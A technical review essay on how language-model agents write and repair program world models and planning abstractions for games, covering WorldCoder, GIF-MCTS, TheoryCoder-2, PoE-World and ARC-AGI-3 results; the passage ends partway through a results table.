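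One way to use a language model's prior knowledge is to have the model choose an agent's actions. In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue that this runs into a "prior-dynamics mismatch", in which the model knows what usually happens, but each game has its own rules, so a move that sounds sensible may not lead to a reward. In a text adventure called Detective, a language model that chose the moves directly stayed at low scores, as did a model trained by trial and error on the game. These failures come from single runs of a model with 3 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about today's largest models. But Tang and colleagues saw the same gap in a stronger model, which solved only about 15% of basic Sokoban levels when it chose its own moves, although it almost certainly knew the game.

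Another approach is to have the model simulate: it reads the history and a proposed action, and predicts what will happen next. According to Li and colleagues, models with special training reach about 99% accuracy on single steps in structured text environments. At that rate, if errors are independent, a 50-step prediction is entirely correct about 61% of the time, and a 100-step prediction about 37%. Models without the special training do worse, picking the right next state more than 75% of the time but rarely exceeding 65% on whole procedures. A program applies the same rule on every call, so it is always right if the rule is right, and if the rule is wrong, the repeated mistake is easier to find.

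The third is to use the model as a policy prior, a set of initial preferences among moves. PriorZero does this. Its neural network learns from play to predict the results of actions, and its search tries out sequences of moves inside that network. At the current position, the search gives equal weight to the language model's preferences and the network's own. Deeper in the search, it uses only the network's, because the imagined positions are lists of numbers with no text for a language model to read. Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with a similar system that had no language model in four text adventures. PriorZero reached high scores sooner in two and ended with higher scores in the other two.

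In PriorZero, the language model's knowledge affects only which moves the search favours. It can suggest trying the key on the door, but the network still has to learn from play that keys open doors. A program that includes this rule from the start lets the agent plan a route through the door before it has seen one open. The first program may be wrong about this game, but a failed prediction shows which rule to change. Xiong and colleagues did not include programs in their comparison, so the case for programs over policy priors rests mostly on argument so far.

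Li and colleagues conclude that code suits worlds whose rules are fixed and can be written down, such as games and software tools. For everyday common sense, they think the language model itself has to make the predictions. This limits the use of programs to give agents human knowledge, because much of that knowledge concerns things like how a friend will take bad news. Keeping some of the knowledge in words is a partial remedy. *Memento 3* (2026) pairs a plain-language rulebook with code that carries out the rules, so that the agent can revise either.

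### What writers leave out

People rarely write down what everybody knows, so a model trained on novels has little direct evidence that walls are solid. This is a serious objection to learning core knowledge from text, but it is weaker for code, because programmers have to spell out some of the assumptions that prose writers leave out. If a programmer forgets to make walls solid, the characters walk through them. The transition function for the locked door needs a line that stops the agent at walls, and so does almost any program with a wall in it.

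Game code is a better source of prior knowledge about games than about the physical world. Two of the 14 effects in EMPA's language are teleporting and wrapping around, in which an object leaves one edge of the screen and reappears at the other. Both break Spelke's principle that objects move along continuous paths. A model that learned from game code should expect solid walls and also occasional teleporters, which is a poor prior for a real house.

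A second objection is that descriptions alone don't teach a model to perceive objects. Someone could read everything ever written about keys and still not be able to pick one out in a photograph. The program-writing agents mostly don't rely on the language model for perception. Tang and colleagues' agent, like EMPA, receives its surroundings as a list of objects, so the language model has to supply only knowledge of how those objects behave.

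Finally, a prior learned from the internet reflects adult knowledge. Wong and colleagues point out that infants model the world well before they can talk, and then learn language from relatively little of it. They call this almost the inverse of how language models develop, since the models start with more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime. The difference hardly matters for game-playing agents, because the players whose speed they are meant to match are not infants. Ahmed and colleagues say the mature intuitive theories of adults determine which tasks are easy or hard to learn.

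Where a model's knowledge comes from matters for the claim that its prior resembles a human one. Adults' knowledge builds on cognitive systems that were working before they learned any words. A model could reproduce what adults write without having similar systems. It would then agree with people about ordinary doors and keys but disagree with them about situations too strange for anyone to have described.

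## How does an agent turn the knowledge into a program it can plan with?

WorldCoder, Tang and colleagues' 2024 agent, starts a game without knowing its rules. It has a list of the visible objects and their properties, a set of named actions and a goal in plain English, such as "open the door". In the original experiments, GPT-4 wrote the program that models the game, and an ordinary search algorithm used that program to choose moves because language models were known to plan badly.

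### From recorded steps to a program

After every action, WorldCoder adds a step to its replay buffer, a record of the state, the action, the next state, the reward, the goal and whether the game ended. It works as follows:

1. It acts at random until the buffer holds ten steps.
2. The language model receives seven recorded steps, drawn at random, and writes a transition function in Python. A separate request produces a reward function, which returns the reward and whether the agent has reached the goal.
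3. WorldCoder runs both functions on every recorded step. If a prediction is wrong, the model receives the program, the failed step, the wrong prediction and a few steps that the program got right, and writes a repaired version. This process, called refinement, can take up to 50 requests.
4. A planner runs the program to find actions that lead to the goal, and the agent takes the first of them. One time in twenty it acts at random instead.
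5. If the outcome contradicts the program, WorldCoder returns to refinement.

In small grids, the planner looks a limited number of steps ahead and calculates how much reward each state can lead to. In larger worlds, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the sequences of moves that look best so far.

Once the program is right, the agent can play without calling the language model again. Learning Sokoban cost about $15 in model calls, and playing it afterward added nothing to that. A new goal takes at most one more call, for a new reward function. By contrast, an agent that asks the model for every move costs more the longer it plays.

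### Choosing which draft to repair

Each repair produces a new draft that the model can also repair, so the agent must choose which draft to repair next. Always repairing the best draft can waste dozens of requests on a program that is fundamentally wrong, while spreading requests evenly neglects drafts that are nearly right. WorldCoder uses a rule called REx, from *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* by Tang, Hu and colleagues. REx treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of pulls between machines that have paid well and machines the gambler has barely tried.

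For each draft, REx keeps a probability distribution over the chance that the next repair will produce a correct program:

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

Here h is the share of the tests that the draft passes, N is the number of failed repairs so far, and C sets how much h matters. REx draws one random number from each draft's distribution and repairs the draft with the highest number.

Suppose C is 10 and there are two drafts, one that reproduces 90% of the recorded steps and one that reproduces 50%. The mean of the distribution is (1 + C·h)/(2 + C + N), which gives 0.83 for the better draft and 0.50 for the other. (The paper prints 2C instead of C in the denominator, which does not match its distribution.) After eight failed repairs, the better draft's mean falls to 0.50, and the two drafts are about equally likely to be chosen for the next request.

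REx typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer requests than simpler rules on programming contests, visual puzzles and a software-verification task, though it didn't reduce requests on the easiest contest problems. It only decides how to allocate requests and uses no knowledge of keys or doors. The language model supplies the content of each repair.

### Fit and optimism

WorldCoder's program has to meet two constraints:

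- Fit: for every recorded step, the program must return exactly the recorded next state, reward and end-of-game signal.
- Optimism: there must be some sequence of actions that, according to the program, leads from the starting state to a positive reward and ends the game.

In the five-by-five grid with the key and the locked door, ten random actions will probably keep the agent on the left-hand side. A program that contains only movement and walls then fits every recorded step. But the agent can't plan with it, because the program has no way to open the door and so no route to the green square. If the agent required only that its program fit the recorded steps, it would keep this one and go on moving at random, which almost never gets it to the green square.

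The optimism constraint rejects the program, so WorldCoder asks the language model why the agent cannot reach the goal, which subgoals it must achieve first, and how to change the code. An obvious change is to add rules that the agent can pick up the key and that the key opens the door. No recorded step supports either rule, but with them the planner finds a route that starts with walking to the key. The agent now has a subgoal, and pursuing it tests the new rules.

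The model can also satisfy the constraint by changing the reward function. Tang and colleagues give the example of a program that rewards touching the key. If the agent touches the key and gets no reward, the program no longer fits what the agent has observed, and the model has to write another. The attempt is still useful because it leaves the agent next to the key.

They also print a full run on a harder task from Minigrid, a collection of small grid games, in which the agent must pick up a green box behind a locked door. The random phase showed only that the agent could turn left and right. The model wrote the rest of the rules before the agent had any evidence for them:

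| Rule the model wrote | What happened when the agent relied on it | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Move forward" works unless a wall is in the way | The locked door stopped the agent | Locked doors block movement |
| "Pick up" takes an object on the agent's own square | The agent could not step onto the key | Objects block movement, and "pick up" also reaches the square in front |
| "Toggle" with a key of the matching colour changes a locked door to "unlocked" | The door changed to "open" | The door changes to "open" |
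| The agent can pick up the box while holding the key | Nothing happened | The agent carries one thing at a time and must drop the key first |

WorldCoder solved this task in at most 100 actions. A standard deep reinforcement-learning agent given the same list of objects had not solved it after 300 million. WorldCoder also failed without the optimism constraint, although it used the same GPT-4. The model's knowledge of keys was of little use until the design prompted the model to apply it.

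The constraint does not require the inventions to be sensible. A program in which dropping the key twice moves the agent straight to the box would satisfy it just as well. The model writes that keys open doors instead only because of its prior.

### A bound on the number of actions

Tang and colleagues also give a theorem about how long the agent can take:

actions to reach the goal ≤ diameter × (logical dimensionality + 1)

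The diameter is the length of the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. The logical dimensionality is the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the others, meaning that for each observation in the set, some program in the agent's program space explains all the others but gets that one wrong.

The argument is that a program meeting both constraints always supplies a plan, and the plan either works or reaches a step that contradicts the program. That step cannot be implied by the earlier ones, because the program reproduced all of those. So the number of contradictions cannot exceed the logical dimensionality, and finding each one takes at most as many actions as the diameter.

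In the five-by-five grid the diameter is 15. The longest trip starts at the top square beside the wall, takes five moves to the key, picks it up, takes three moves to the door, opens it and takes five more to a right-hand corner. If the program space leaves ten yes-or-no rules open, and each needs its own observation to settle it, the bound is 15 × 11 = 165 actions. If the space also includes programs that list all 240 combinations of state and action separately, which Python allows, the agent learns nothing about the others from observing one, and the bound rises to 15 × 241 = 3,615.

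The theorem assumes that nothing in the game is random, that the planner always finds the best plan, and that the language model always delivers a program meeting both constraints. It also assumes that the program space contains the true rules. Python can express any fixed rule for a grid like this, but in practice a rule that the model never writes is outside the space. That could include a door that opens only for an agent with empty hands. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In Sokoban, a box in a corner stays there, so some states can't be reached from others and the bound is infinite.

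The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that independent observations stay independent when new ones arrive. Suppose a door opens when the agent sets a dial at or above an unknown threshold from 1 to 100. A failure at 40 makes an earlier failure at 39 redundant, so an independent set has at most two observations. With one action per attempt, the theorem then implies that the agent succeeds within three attempts, but an agent that always tries the lowest number not yet ruled out could need 100. Using the length of the longest sequence of observations in which none follows from the earlier ones closes this gap, and the figures for the grid stay the same.

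The bound has no term for the language model, so it would hold for any program writer that kept producing programs that met both constraints, even one that knew nothing about keys. Prior knowledge helps by making the invented rules right more often, and each correct guess avoids a contradiction. The printed run with the green box had only four contradictions.

### Results on three kinds of world

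In Sokoban, WorldCoder received the goal "win the game" and had a working program within 50 actions. The program also solved levels with more boxes but failed on those with five or more, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the planner. Deep reinforcement-learning agents needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes, and GPT-4 choosing its own moves failed on most of the basic levels. The optimism constraint made little difference because each box pushed onto a target earns a point, so random play soon finds some reward.

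The paper acknowledges that GPT-4 "already knows about Sokoban from its pretraining data", so the researchers also tested WorldCoder on a version with a pair of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks one of them. WorldCoder learned the new rules, including the blocking, and used the teleporters as shortcuts, which it could not have done by reciting the rules of standard Sokoban. But teleporters are common in games, so the result is weaker evidence that WorldCoder can learn rules no game has used.

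The Minigrid experiments tested whether WorldCoder could reuse a program across tasks. The agent played five tasks in order: an empty room, a key and a door, opening a door, fetching a ball of a given colour, and picking up a box behind a locked door. For each new task, the language model edited the existing program. Opening a door requires no new rules after the key-and-door task, and WorldCoder solved it immediately with only a new reward function. When WorldCoder started each task from scratch, it needed more episodes and solved the harder tasks only with the optimism constraint. The deep reinforcement-learning agent needed 10,000 to 100,000 steps on most of the tasks.

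A variant of WorldCoder that asked GPT-4 to write a reward function for each new goal, without checking that the program allowed the agent to reach it, had trouble following new instructions. So without a test, GPT-4 did not reliably turn even a simple instruction like "open the door" into correct code.

AlfWorld is a simulated household in which the agent has to find, heat, cool and put away objects. GPT-4 wrote a program of more than 250 lines. The agent usually succeeded in its first episode, after about 20 exploratory steps, and later episodes led to small corrections, such as requiring a fridge to be open before it can cool anything. Without the optimism constraint, the agent never earned a reward. A score that favoured plans sharing words with the goal also helped the planner here. In the paper's example program, the functions for heating an object and for using one are still empty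 placeholders. The fit constraint would reveal these gaps only after the agent had tried those actions.

### What the model supplies and what the data correct

WorldCoder uses the language model's prior knowledge to write the first draft of the program, choose repairs, and invent rules and goals. The first draft contributed least in the run printed in the paper. GPT-4 wrote code for turning left and right, and added a comment that the other actions did not seem to do anything.

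Repairing the program drew on more knowledge. When the locked door stopped the agent, many changes to the program would have fitted what the agent had recorded, the narrowest being to make that one square impassable. GPT-4 wrote that locked doors block movement, a rule that also applies to the next level. Inventing rules drew on the most knowledge. Before the agent had touched a key, the model wrote that a key opens only doors of its own colour, which is correct in Minigrid.

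Through play, the agent corrects only the rules that its plans rely on, or that an occasional random action happens to test. In the printed run, the key and the door had the same colour, so nothing tested the colour rule. If that rule had been wrong, the agent would not have corrected it until a level with mismatched colours.

The designers also supplied knowledge. The code template they gave GPT-4 lists keys, doors, boxes, balls and lava before the agent has encountered any of them. The actions have names such as "pick up", and each recorded step comes with a sentence describing what changed. In the key-and-door task, the goal reads "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", which is most of the plan. The reinforcement-learning agent had the same objects but could not use the words. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a language model's knowledge speeds up learning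 when the environment is labelled in English, but they do not show how much of the speedup would remain without the labels.

### Writing the program from a manual

Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) independently developed program world models at about the same time, in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*. Their method, GIF-MCTS, gives the language model a written description of the environment and checks its programs against recordings made in advance, rather than exploring the environment. Most environments had ten recordings of at most 100 steps each, five of random play and five of moderately good play.

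The method's name stands for "Generate, Improve and Fix with Monte Carlo Tree Search". The search tree is made up of programs instead of game positions, and each branch is one of three requests to the model:

- Generate: complete a program from its opening lines, which grow by two at each level of the tree.
- Improve: revise a whole program in the light of one wrong prediction.
- Fix: repair a program that crashes, using the error message.

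Dainese and colleagues tested it on 18 environments, from balancing a pole to controlling a simulated humanoid. They compared it with their own version of WorldCoder, which kept the repair rule but used the same descriptions and fixed recordings as their method. Accuracy is the share of next states, rewards and endings that the program predicts correctly. Return is how well a planner does with the program, scaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches planning with the real environment.

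| Language model and actions | Accuracy, GIF-MCTS | Accuracy, WorldCoder | Return, GIF-MCTS | Return, WorldCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, discrete | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, continuous | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, discrete | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 70B, continuous | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

GIF-MCTS did better than WorldCoder throughout, though the gap is well within the margin of error with GPT-4 Turbo on discrete actions, where the agent picks from a short list. Dainese and colleagues think GIF-MCTS wins because it can start afresh from partial programs, while their version of WorldCoder wrote one program and kept revising it. The type of environment mattered more than the method. Both methods did well on discrete actions and badly on continuous ones, such as setting the force on a joint. A reinforcement-learning method trained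 on the same recordings did worse than the programs on discrete actions and better on continuous ones.

Small errors in a program can ruin a plan. In a simplified version of the game Read to Fight Monsters, the model had to work out from a manual which item defeats which monster. With 50 requests to GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS produced a perfect program and a return of 1. WorldCoder's program was 64% accurate, and planning with it was no better than random play. Recordings contain few endings and even fewer victories, so a program can be right about most steps and still be wrong about how to win. WorldCoder's optimism constraint partly addresses this problem by rejecting any program in which the agent cannot win.

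GIF-MCTS is weaker evidence that language models hold prior knowledge of the world, because the manual states many of the rules and the model mostly has to translate them into code. The 18 environments also come from a public library whose code GPT-4 may have seen, although an accuracy of 0.40 on the continuous ones doesn't suggest that it was reproducing that code from memory. The perfect program for the simplified monster game cannot have been a copy, because nobody had published that game.

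### After GPT-4

The GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest as measures of what language models can write. Current coding agents routinely write programs of 250 lines and work on whole software projects. According to *Code World Model*, researchers already use such agents to build executable world models for interactive benchmarks, and have transferred the skill of writing game rules to smaller models.

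Newer methods also search for repairs differently. REx rates a draft only by its score and history, regardless of what a repair would do. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) describes CodeTriage, which learns to choose the next edit to try based on the content of each proposed edit. *From Search to Policy* (2026) uses a REx-like search only during training, and the trained model then writes better programs without extra search. Its first-attempt success rate was up to 4.4 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

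WorldCoder assumes a world without chance, and using a newer language model does not change that. *CASSANDRA* (2026) had to restrict WorldCoder to the predictable variables of a business simulation before comparing it with its own method. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) reports that WorldCoder fails on some complex tasks that an agent planning with abstract concepts can solve.

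The original experiments would also be harder to interpret if they were repeated with newer models. Tang and colleagues printed complete programs for Sokoban and the locked-door task in their paper, and later models have probably trained on them. If one of those models wrote the right rules for the locked-door task on its first attempt, that would be poor evidence of general knowledge about keys.

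## Can the model also supply the abstract concepts that people plan with?

WorldCoder's planner works in single moves, so a correct program may not be enough when the goal is many moves away. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) reran WorldCoder with a weaker recent model, GPT-6 Luna, on the task of picking up a box behind a locked door. The planner used up its 24 hours of computing time without finding a route to the box, although WorldCoder had solved a task of this type in its original experiments. The researchers blame a lack of heuristics, rules of thumb for judging which states are closer to the goal.

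People rarely plan move by move. Someone facing that level thinks of getting the key, opening the door and taking the box, and works out the individual moves along the way. An agent can do the same if it has concepts such as "open the door".

### From three operators to ten moves

An agent that plans at two levels needs two descriptions of the game. The upper one is a list of abstract operators, each with preconditions, which must hold before the agent uses it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Three operators cover the five-by-five grid with the key and the locked door:

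```
pick_up(key)
    precondition: the agent is not holding the key
    effect:       the agent is holding the key

open(door, key)
    precondition: the agent is holding the key, and the key fits the door
    effect:       the door is open

reach(square, door)
    precondition: the door leads to the square and is open
    effect:       the agent is on the square
```

Researchers usually write operators in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, because fast planning programs for it already exist. Such a planner can work backwards from the green square. Reaching it requires an open door, opening the door requires the key, and the agent can pick up the key straight away. The resulting three-step plan includes no details about walls or directions.

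The lower description is a transition function like the one WorldCoder writes. To connect the two levels, the agent needs a predicate for each condition, which is a short Python test that returns true or false for any state. For example, the predicate for holding the key checks whether the agent is carrying the key. For each operator in turn, the agent uses the transition function to run a breadth-first search. It tries all sequences of one move, then two, and so on, until the predicate for the operator's effect returns true.

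| Operator | The search ends when | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| pick_up(key) | the agent holds the key | down, down, pick up |
| open(door, key) | the door is open | up, up, right, open |
| reach(green square, door) | the agent is on the green square | right, right, right |

These are the same ten moves as before. With six possible actions, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sequences of ten moves. The three short searches, of three, four and three moves, have 216, 1,296 and 216 sequences. Splitting the search is unnecessary in a grid this small, because a search that skips states it has already visited needs at most 240 calls to the program. But every object that can change multiplies the number of states, and ten doors that can each be open or shut multiply it by 1,024.

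Operators save work by omitting details, but they can omit too much. For example, pick_up doesn't require that the agent can get to the key. If the key were behind a second locked door, the planner could still put picking it up first, and the search for moves would then find no route.

### TheoryCoder: people write the operators

Ahmed and colleagues supplied the abstractions themselves in TheoryCoder, their theory-based agent from 2025. They used general abstractions such as "move to", arguing that human players already have such concepts when they start a new game. The language model only had to learn the low-level program for each game. The researchers compared TheoryCoder with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which planned the moves directly. Both received a description of the domain. The table shows how many language model calls each made.

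| Game | TheoryCoder | o1 planning directly |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 1 | 25 |
| Push Boulders | 1 | 19 |
| BabyAI | 2 | 49 |
| Baba Is You | 7 | 39 |

BabyAI is a grid game with keys, doors and instructions in English. In Baba Is You, the player changes the rules by pushing words around, which may be why TheoryCoder's advantage is smallest there.

The comparison is clearer evidence for the value of a reusable program, which WorldCoder also has, than for the value of the operators. The counts also leave out how many moves each agent made in the game, so they don't measure sample efficiency.

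Writing the operators by hand also repeats the problem with EMPA, whose designers put much of its prior knowledge into its language. TheoryCoder's designers supplied less, but they still chose the concepts it planned with.

### TheoryCoder-2: the model writes them

TheoryCoder-2, from February 2026, has the language model write the operators as well. The model receives the starting state of a level, a description of the game in English, any operators it has already written, and three toy examples: putting a mug on a table, eating an apple and clearing a blocked window. None of the examples involves keys, but clearing a window has the same form as opening a door, since both change one property of one object from false to true. The model then writes the predicates, and uses some recorded random moves to help it write the transition function.

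Ahmed and colleagues tested the agent on 13 tasks: a labyrinth, a maze, Sokoban, five BabyAI levels and five levels of MiniHack, which is based on the dungeon game NetHack. They ordered the tasks as a curriculum, with simple levels before levels that combine the same skills. They counted the tokens (pieces of text) that the language model read and wrote. Two of the paper's printed totals omit some tasks, so the last column gives the sum of its figures for all 13.

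| Agent | Printed total | Sum over all 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TheoryCoder-2 | 121,529 | 121,529 |
| TheoryCoder-2 without the curriculum | 268,241 | 268,241 |
| TheoryCoder-2 without the separate planner | 267,180 | 342,113 |
| Language model planning directly | 157,206 | 157,226 |
| Language model writing new PDDL files for each task | 443,307 | 443,307 |
| WorldCoder | 437,719 | 678,294 |

WorldCoder's printed total leaves out two BabyAI levels. With them included, it used between five and six times as many tokens as TheoryCoder-2.

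The comparison with direct planning is closer, since direct planning used fewer tokens on seven of the 13 tasks. Without its curriculum, TheoryCoder-2 used 70% more tokens than direct planning overall, so its lower total with the curriculum depends on meeting the levels in a helpful order and reusing what it wrote. Three BabyAI levels that combine picking things up with unlocking doors account for 87% of the curriculum's benefit. TheoryCoder-2 used about 42,000 tokens to learn the two skills on earlier levels, then 2,000 to 2,500 on each combined level, where direct planning used 30,000 to 50,000.

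According to the paper's text, no agent solved the second combined level, and only TheoryCoder-2 solved both the first and the third. The total therefore counts TheoryCoder-2's low token use on the second level (2,528 tokens) as a reduction in tokens, even though it failed that level. The paper's general claim that the agent can combine its abstractions to solve variations of this level is based on two successes in three attempts.

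It is hard to tell from the MiniHack results how much the operators themselves help. TheoryCoder-2 wrote a "move to" operator on the first level and needed no further tokens on the next three. WorldCoder also needed none on those three levels, so the reusable program was enough to avoid the extra tokens. The hardest level, where the agent has to kill a minotaur with a wand, gives better evidence that abstraction helps. WorldCoder failed that level, while TheoryCoder-2 wrote a single "attack" operator that covers picking up the wand, aiming it and firing it.

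### What the model had to invent

The model wrote adequate operators for all these games from the first view of the level, before making any moves. However, the English description of each game already contained much of the operators' content. For BabyAI, the researchers explained that a locked door opens if the agent has the key of the same colour, that closed doors block the way, and that the agent picks up a key from the square next to it. Their description of the wand level even gave the order of the button presses. As with the manuals in GIF-MCTS, the model was largely translating rules it had been given, so its success is weaker evidence of prior knowledge in the strict sense.

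The model did decide how to divide the game into operators, what each required and what to leave out. Ahmed and colleagues found that its operators had similar preconditions and effects to ones they had written by hand, and the two versions solved similar shares of the tasks. The prompt pushed the model toward similar operators by asking for as few as possible and forbidding predicates about spatial relations. As a result, the planner can't infer from the operators that a door is in the way. The plan requires opening the door only if the model lists it as a goal, which is probably why another prompt includes an instruction, in capitals, to consider subgoals and not to assume a single goal.

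The link between operators and the game was sensitive to how the researchers represented objects. They first represented an open door as an item named "open_door" and a closed one as "closed_door", and the model wrote predicates that wrongly relied on an open door disappearing from the state. When they represented each door as one object with true-or-false properties for closed and locked, the model consistently wrote correct predicates. In this experiment, the researchers had to build into the data something people take for granted, that a door is still the same door after it opens.

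### Judging an abstraction

Ahmed and colleagues say there is no systematic way to measure how good the model's abstractions are. They compared the abstractions with operators they had made by hand, and did not ask players which steps they plan in. Calling the abstractions "comparable to hand-made" therefore describes how useful they are, but gives little evidence of whether the model divides a game up as people do.

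An agent whose program predicts a game more accurately doesn't always play better. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) tested agents that build programs modelling unfamiliar games. One version repaired its program automatically after every failed check, while the other let the agent decide when to ask for a new or repaired program. Automatic repair produced much more accurate programs but a lower score, 83.07 against 88.49, on a scale that rewards finishing with no more moves than people need. These are single runs, and with the newest models every version scores above 98. Still, the results suggest that an abstraction must help the agent choose its next move as well as describe the game accurately.

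Another way to evaluate an abstraction is to measure how much information it lets the agent discard. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes programs that turn the text of an agent's past interactions into a few lasting variables. In AlfWorld, the simulated household, many of these programs tracked properties such as whether an object was clean or hot and discarded the rest. For tasks with two objects, and for experiments about forces in a science simulator, the programs kept little more than the recent history, so they saved few tokens.

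Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, come closest to a formal score. Their simulated robots work on a tabletop where things happen without the robot, as when a jug fills under a running tap. An operator in their system can therefore take effect after a delay, and some processes need no action from the robot once they have started. A language model looks at recordings and proposes predicates, each a short Python function that can put a question to a model that sees images. The system then looks for the set of predicates with the highest value of

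P(recordings | processes) × P(processes) × P(predicates)

in which the last two terms favour short descriptions and few predicates. With 20 proposed predicates there are over a million possible sets, so the system starts with none and adds one at a time, which requires at most 210 comparisons. The agent also revises its model after failures. In the researchers' example, a first plan spills the water and the next one succeeds.

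Across five simulated environments, the learned abstractions matched or outperformed those that people had engineered. These results are better evidence of common sense than results with BabyAI doors, because taps and falling dominoes belong to everyday life. But the researchers assume "an unfamiliar environment, but not an unfamiliar body". The robot starts with skills such as picking and placing, some basic predicates, and one or two demonstrations.

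### Common sense or game convention?

The operator for unlocking a door combines knowledge of the everyday world with knowledge of game conventions. Locked doors block the way and keys open them in houses as well as in games. Games add the conventions that a red key opens every red door and that a key goes into your inventory when you face it and press a button. A model could get the operator right from either kind of knowledge, and testing it in BabyAI can't show which one it used because the doors there follow both.

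A door that opens only for an agent with empty hands would separate them and expose a weakness of planning at two levels. After the first failure, the agent could correct its transition function, but if the operator still required the agent to hold the key, the planner would keep sending it to fetch one. TheoryCoder-2 uses play to correct its program but not its operators, and Ahmed and colleagues leave learning operators by trial and error to future work.

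There is some direct evidence that models rely on game conventions. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, players get no instructions, stated goal or names for anything. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) covers 160 recorded attempts by two leading models of the time. The models repeatedly mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Minigrid. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout, in which a bat knocks a ball against bricks, and scored nothing. The models did supply abstract concepts in these cases, but the concepts were wrong, and the models wasted moves acting on them.

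Some models plan worse without meaningful names, even when the structure is fully specified. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) includes a test that replaces every name in a set of PDDL problems with a random string. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the ordinary problems and none of the renamed ones. A classical planner works the same way whatever the names are, which is a good reason to leave the planning to it. But the model still has to write the operators, and meaningful names may help it a great deal with that.

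Models can also find structure in data that lacks meaningful names. When Six and colleagues gave a language model recordings of a block-stacking game with anonymous labels, it inferred that one field represented a stack and another represented the object in the agent's hand. It was worse at identifying the agent, and in some mazes it mistook the agent's marker for a fixed object.

For ARC-AGI-3, Courtis and colleagues built an agent that forms its own object types and notices when they are inadequate. It groups its observations by type of object, action and circumstances. Suppose it has tried to open six doors and three of them opened. In a world without chance, the same action on the same type in the same circumstances should always have the same result, so some distinction is missing. The language model looks for a property that divides the mixed group, such as whether the agent was carrying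 a key. Each new group then gets a priority for further experiments:

1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of observations)

Three identical results give a priority of 0.25 and a single result gives 0.5, so the agent prefers to test what it has seen least. Without this bookkeeping, the agent completed 12 of the 25 public games instead of 20. Here the agent gets the concept "needs a key" from the pattern of failures, although the model's prior knowledge helps it think of the right property to check.

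Choosing concepts early can also do harm. In a study of one game, Courtis and colleagues tried four ways of organising the program's code. Requiring the program to keep its rules inside separate object types led to the worst predictions for new situations. In some runs, the model settled on the wrong types while it was still uncertain, and repairing them took a lot of work.

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. In one game, the model's notes contain a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2 and then shorten the first to length 1. A separate line lists the screen coordinates of the control for each operation. The plan therefore has two levels, and no researcher wrote its operators. The game contains no words,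 so the model had to recognise for itself that something on the screen was extending. However, the notes come from the eighth level, after a good deal of play, so they don't show how much of the idea the model had at the start.

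## Does the method work outside simple, fully visible grid worlds?

In most of the experiments so far, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the agent can see everything that matters. WorldCoder relies on both conditions, because it rejects any program that gets even one recorded step wrong. Suppose the room with the locked door also contains a guard who steps left or right at random. If the recordings show the guard moving both ways from the same position, no program that returns a single next state can reproduce them all. Hidden objects cause a similar problem. If the key is in one of two closed boxes, opening the left-hand box can give different results in rooms that look identical.

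Exact tests also don't work for continuous motion. A program that gives a rolling ball slightly too much friction gets every position a little wrong, so it fails the same tests as a program in which the ball rolls uphill. Other players are a problem because their choices depend on aims the state does not list. Large games are also hard to get right. If a game has 100 rules and the language model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, only about one first draft in 170 is entirely correct.

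### Hundreds of small programs

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones, which they call experts. Each describes one effect, such as "a player touching a ladder gets a vertical velocity of −4". The system multiplies their predictions together:

P(next state | past, action) ∝ P₁(next state | past, action)^θ₁ × P₂(next state | past, action)^θ₂ × …

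The language model writes ordinary Python that sets one value. PoE-World turns this into a probability distribution that peaks at that value and gives every other value a little probability. An expert that doesn't apply gives every value the same probability, so it has no effect. An optimiser adjusts the weights θ to make the recorded steps as probable as possible, and PoE-World deletes experts whose weight falls below 0.01.

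Suppose a player presses "right" while touching a wall. One expert predicts a velocity of +2 because of the key press, and another predicts 0 because of the wall. With invented probabilities, they combine like this:

| Velocity | Key-press expert | Wall expert | Combined, weights 1 and 1 | Combined, weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
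| +2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Equal weights leave two outcomes equally likely, as a model of the random guard requires. If players in the recordings always stop at walls, the optimiser raises the wall expert's weight, and the combined prediction moves toward 0.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The agent started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play, and then played for at most 3,000 steps. The player scored no points in the Montezuma's Revenge demonstration. The researchers also built a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a rearranged room, and gave the agent no demonstrations of either.

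| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing moves | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
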